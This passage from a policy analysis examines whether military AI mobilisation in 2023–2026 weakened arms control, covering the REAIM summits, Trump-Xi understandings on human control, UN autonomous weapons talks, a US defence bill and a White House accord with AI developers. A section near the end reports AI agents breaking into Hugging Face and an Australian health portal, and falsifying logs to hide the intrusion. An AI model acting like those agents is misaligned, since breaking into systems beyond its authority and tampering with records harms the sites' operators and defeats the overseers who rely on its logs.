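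Wartime rivalry can also discourage governments from asking for talks. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* compares this reluctance to that of enemies in a war, who fear that offering to negotiate will make them look ready to accept painful concessions. Washington, for example, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for an arms agreement. A government that has told its public it is mobilising may find it especially awkward to offer talks.

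### Whether China would gain by cheating

Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control altogether. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in frontier models and chips, so a treaty that slowed other countries while China secretly sped up would help it catch up. They conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent.

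Past treaties give them some support. Germany evaded the limits of the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union used a ban it had signed as cover for its biological weapons programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that Washington often hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. That would make a cheating state less afraid of punishment even if inspectors caught it.

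Their argument about verification is less consistent. They call verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein, and because inspectors cannot cap computing or engineering talent. (They say Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) But their strategy depends on controlling the supply of advanced chips, which they think could remain in Western and allied hands for up to ten years. Export controls can work only if Washington can find and block enough chips to hold China back, and if it can do that, it can probably also count enough of them to notice a very large training run.

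States can reach a useful agreement even when they hope to gain an advantage from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. China may want to slow the United States, which may want to preserve its lead, but both could still prefer a verified limit to an unrestricted race.

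Ferguson thinks that China needs a deal now because it fears an American attack while it is behind, whereas the Soviet Union was not ready to limit its strategic forces until it had caught up. He suggests that the United States and China use their shared dominance to stop the spread of the most dangerous models. He may be right, but his own comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. A weaker state may refuse a deal that would keep it behind, as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, and Japan left the naval treaties once it no longer accepted a smaller fleet.

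Good monitoring would make China's intentions less important, because China would soon lose the benefits of the agreement if it cheated. But inspections would harm China more than the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find it harder to decide whether to accept them, since a visitor there can learn things that a free press would already have reported elsewhere. China might therefore reject intrusive inspections even if it meant to comply, and the United States might read the refusal as proof of cheating, as it did with Iraq. Dodge and Hochberg have a strong case against a treaty that relied on China's promise, but a much weaker one against a limit on very large training runs that both sides could check mainly by counting chips and monitoring power use.

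## Which limits governments and developers have accepted

If military urgency makes restraint less likely, governments would have accepted fewer or weaker limits as they mobilised. But urgency may also encourage restraint, and some agreements would then have followed frightening incidents. The record from February 2023 to December 2026 gives some support to both predictions, though it is difficult to interpret because hardly any of the commitments are binding and most policy changes have several possible causes.

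The main commitments on the use of military AI are these:

| Commitment | Subject | Parties | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First REAIM summit, February 2023 | Responsible military use in general | About 60 states, including the US and China | None | None |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | Testing, training, oversight and legal review | 58 states after a year, without China or Russia | None | None, though endorsers meet |
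| Second REAIM summit, September 2024 | Similar, plus human control of nuclear weapons | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | None | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | US and China | None | None |
| Third REAIM summit, February 2026 | Putting earlier principles into practice | 35 of 85 countries attending, without the US or China | None | None |
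| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | US and China, by the American account | None, and no written text | None |
| UN mandate, November 2026 | Rules on autonomous weapons, still to be written | The 128 parties to a UN convention | A duty to keep working, not a limit | Nothing to check yet |
| US defence bill for 2027 | Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | US only | Binding if enacted | Testers, incident records and Congress |

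### Three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. The text from the first summit, in The Hague, called for responsible use without defining it. The second summit, in Seoul, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which China did not sign.

The third summit met in Spain in February 2026. Its text, Pathways to Action, was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. Hiebert writes that it drew on a report by a commission of experts, who called for human responsibility at every stage from design to operation, a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes, and a permanent international dialogue on military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text.

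The American refusal fits the pessimistic case fairly well. Washington had signed the first two texts but declined the third, about four weeks after Hegseth's AI memo. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, blames rivalry between the United States and China, neither of which wants to give up a technological advantage for the sake of caution. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

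The war with Iran cannot explain the refusal, because it started later that month. The United States had a new president who disliked this kind of agreement, whatever the military situation. China had dropped out in 2024 without declaring any AI mobilisation. Some delegates told reporters that tension between Washington and its allies had made other countries hesitant to sign, which has little to do with AI.

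Several countries that were expanding their military AI, including France, Britain and Ukraine, signed the text. They could easily sign and still buy more AI, because the text is voluntary and nobody checks whether signatories follow it.

The 2023 Political Declaration was probably even easier for the United States to accept. It asks states to review the legality of new weapons, test them throughout their lives and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 already required the Pentagon to do much of this. An early draft of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

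### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this specific limit on use in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want, and neither can check the other's command system.

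Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems.

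Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that a person must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself. Later in the same interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. An attack on a city by 500 drones that each picked their own targets would meet that second standard if a general ordered it. So would nearly every operation now planned, including those of an Autonomous Warfare Command.

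Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The agreement as Bessent described it would not prevent this, because a person would still be "involved".

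The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the 2024 statement but much weaker evidence of restraint. It still shows that two governments competing hard in military AI are willing to endorse human control in principle. Bessent explained why this was possible when he told CNBC that the agreement on military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that the AI race was a separate matter in which the United States "must stay ahead".

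### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Most international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The parties held a review conference from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but only after American and Russian diplomats had weakened the draft. The experts had left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries supported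 binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The parties agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", with experts to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said that a binding text was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties have moved from discussing elements to developing a text, but none of them has to change any weapons in the meantime.

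In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. The result in Geneva therefore reflects the consensus rule and the positions of a few military powers more than what most governments want.

The United States had opposed a binding treaty for years before mobilisation, and under President Biden it proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. In 2026 it also declined a voluntary text at the REAIM summit and helped to remove safeguards from the UN draft. Mobilisation may have contributed to that change.

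Countries at war also took different positions. Russia obstructed the talks, but Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported. Ukraine depends on drones at least as much as Russia does. Perhaps it expected the proposal to fail, or judged that its own drones would comply because a pilot usually chooses the target. It also needs the goodwill of the European governments that favour binding rules, which may have influenced its position.

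Some observers want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the UN convention, where any single country can block an agreement. States did this for landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty also provides some of the best recent evidence for the pessimistic case, because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from it in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, even if many states joined at the start.

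### The American defence bill

The strictest limits on use under discussion in Washington come from Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association describes several requirements that would make this flexible standard more concrete:

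- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
- The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also put Directive 3000.09's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not do so.

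The records could matter most, because investigators could use them to find out what a system had proposed and on what basis. Neither the REAIM texts nor the Shenzhen understanding has such a mechanism. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as intended, and the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and mostly leaves the details to the department. But it is broader in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House text calls for guidelines on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. These would cover decision-support systems like Maven, which the directive leaves out.

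Neither version slows military AI. The Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee presents its proposed robotics command as a way to adopt "the future of warfare". LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous defence act, for 2026, many meant to speed up adoption. That act also set up a committee of senior officials to decide how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

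Mobilisation seems to have helped produce the Senate's limits. The Arms Control Association attributes the senators' interest to growing unease about the administration's AI policies, including the demand for "any lawful use" and the measures against Anthropic. The Republican majority accepted text that Democrats had largely written. Urgency can thus encourage restraint even without fear of AI itself, because legislators may react against an executive they think is moving too fast. But Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

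### Washington and Beijing on AI development

Commitments on development are newer, and few of them limit anything.

| Commitment | Subject | Parties | Legal force | Means of checking | Limits development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Sharing views and warnings | US and China | None known | None published | No |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Not yet defined | US and China | None | None | Not yet |
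| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and audits | Six US companies and the White House | Voluntary | Auditors and board committees | Sets conditions, not a pace |
| Super Intelligence Force | Oversight and a report within 120 days | US executive branch | An official body, not a law | Its report, if published | No |
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Outside evaluators and a slower pace | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the evaluators only | Voluntary | Evaluators inside the company | Only if others join |

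The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials talked in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this their first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting did not lead to regular talks, so the new dialogue may not last either.

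On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for AI incidents. It did not say who would run the channel, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. An AI agent breaking into a website in the other country is one likely trigger.

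Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit on 19 November, which met the deadline if a conversation between presidents counts as the exchange. It is unclear whether technical officials also held a session, which they would need to do to compare testing methods.

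Trump's remarks that week seemed contradictory. On the 19th he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

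The two positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules that many countries write together but will accept light ones that he negotiates with China. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which would probably rule out a cap on training runs.

Xi Jinping called in the summer for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. China risks little by calling for such measures as long as Washington refuses to negotiate worldwide rules. China also refused to sign the last two REAIM texts, which is a reason to wait for a specific proposal before giving Xi much credit.

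### What American developers promised

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the most concrete commitment on AI development from this period. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. No Chinese developer signed, and the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that company boards will only "aim" to have an independent committee review compliance by the same date.

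An auditor could be a real check, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the White House has not promised to publish the results. The accord also does not ask anyone to train a smaller model or to wait. In this respect it is weaker than a promise that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024, before the present mobilisation. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise was also voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds.

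In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for more than the accord contains. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) mentions that Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed the idea of a slower pace. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the same theme, added public pressure but was not binding.

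The companies agreed to admit evaluators, which each could do alone, but not to slow down together. The racing models would predict this, since admitting an evaluator probably puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. American competition law could also make it risky for companies to agree to slow down without government permission.

The government's own contribution is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early 2027 if the 120 days began when Trump appointed Clayton in early October. The report could recommend real conditions on development. But so far the task force has mostly helped companies schedule voluntary steps, and Trump dismisses claims that AI could take over the world.

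### Whether the agent incidents acted as a shock

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents.

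Conditions were unusually good for a shock to lead to restraint. An American company's software was clearly responsible, so the US government could not blame China, and modest remedies such as better controls and faster warnings were easy to think of.

The break-in at Hugging Face cannot have caused Trump and Xi's decision to hold an AI dialogue, because they agreed to it in May, two months earlier. The break-in is more likely to have prompted the incident channel. The White House announced the channel in September, after Bessent had named uncontrolled agents among the risks the two sides had discussed, the news site Arab48 reported.

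The accord also addresses behaviour much like that in the incidents. Its technical controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is almost a description of what happened to Hugging Face. The incidents probably influenced that wording.

The incidents' influence on the decision to act at all is harder to judge. In the same month, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. His change of tone in November came after a series of technology failures in the United States, which led him to replace the White House cyber director, but also after elections in which voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. By then he also had three summits with Xi in 2026, and governments like to have something to announce at a summit. Minutes of the May meeting would help show whether officials had already planned an incident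 channel. If they had, the incidents probably affected the channel's details more than the decision to create it.

Even on a generous reading, the shock led to warnings and internal controls but not to a slower pace. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Liao expects lethal mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider. The summer's incidents caused far less alarm than the Cuban missile crisis, so they are weak evidence of the effect a real catastrophe would have.

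Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had no visible effect on limits on use. After the break-in, American diplomats still weakened the UN draft in September and opposed binding rules in November. This is not very surprising, because the agents involved were not weapons.

### Commitments made while mobilising

In the United States, mobilisation and promises of restraint often came within days of each other.

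| 2026 | Mobilisation | Decision on limits |
|---|---|---|
| January to February | Hegseth's AI memo (9 January) | US declines the REAIM text (February) |
| June | NSPM-11 (5 June) | Senate committee approves rules on autonomous weapons (10 June) |
| September | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command (30 September) | Incident channel with China (25 September) and White House accord (29 September) |
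| November | Planning memo for the command (30 November) | Shenzhen understanding (19 November) and opposition to a binding UN mandate (20 November) |

A mobilising government evidently still accepts some limits. In one week in November, the Trump administration claimed an agreement with China on human control of military AI and opposed a binding mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. An objection to binding rules only partly explains the difference, because Washington had also refused the REAIM text in February, which was voluntary. Trump seems to prefer commitments he can negotiate with one rival or a few companies, and he might have had the same preference in peacetime.

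None of the commitments that governments accepted in 2026 required them to cancel a weapon, delay a deployment or stop a training run, so they were easy to combine with mobilisation. The same was true of the Political Declaration and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which had no legal force or inspections for mobilisation to weaken. The clearest loss on the American side was the willingness to join other countries in voluntary texts on military use. US talks with China and arrangements with developers expanded, though from a very low base.

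The Senate's draft is the main exception to this pattern, because it would impose duties that the Pentagon could not waive and create records that Congress could request. It came from legislators who support military AI but do not run the mobilisation.
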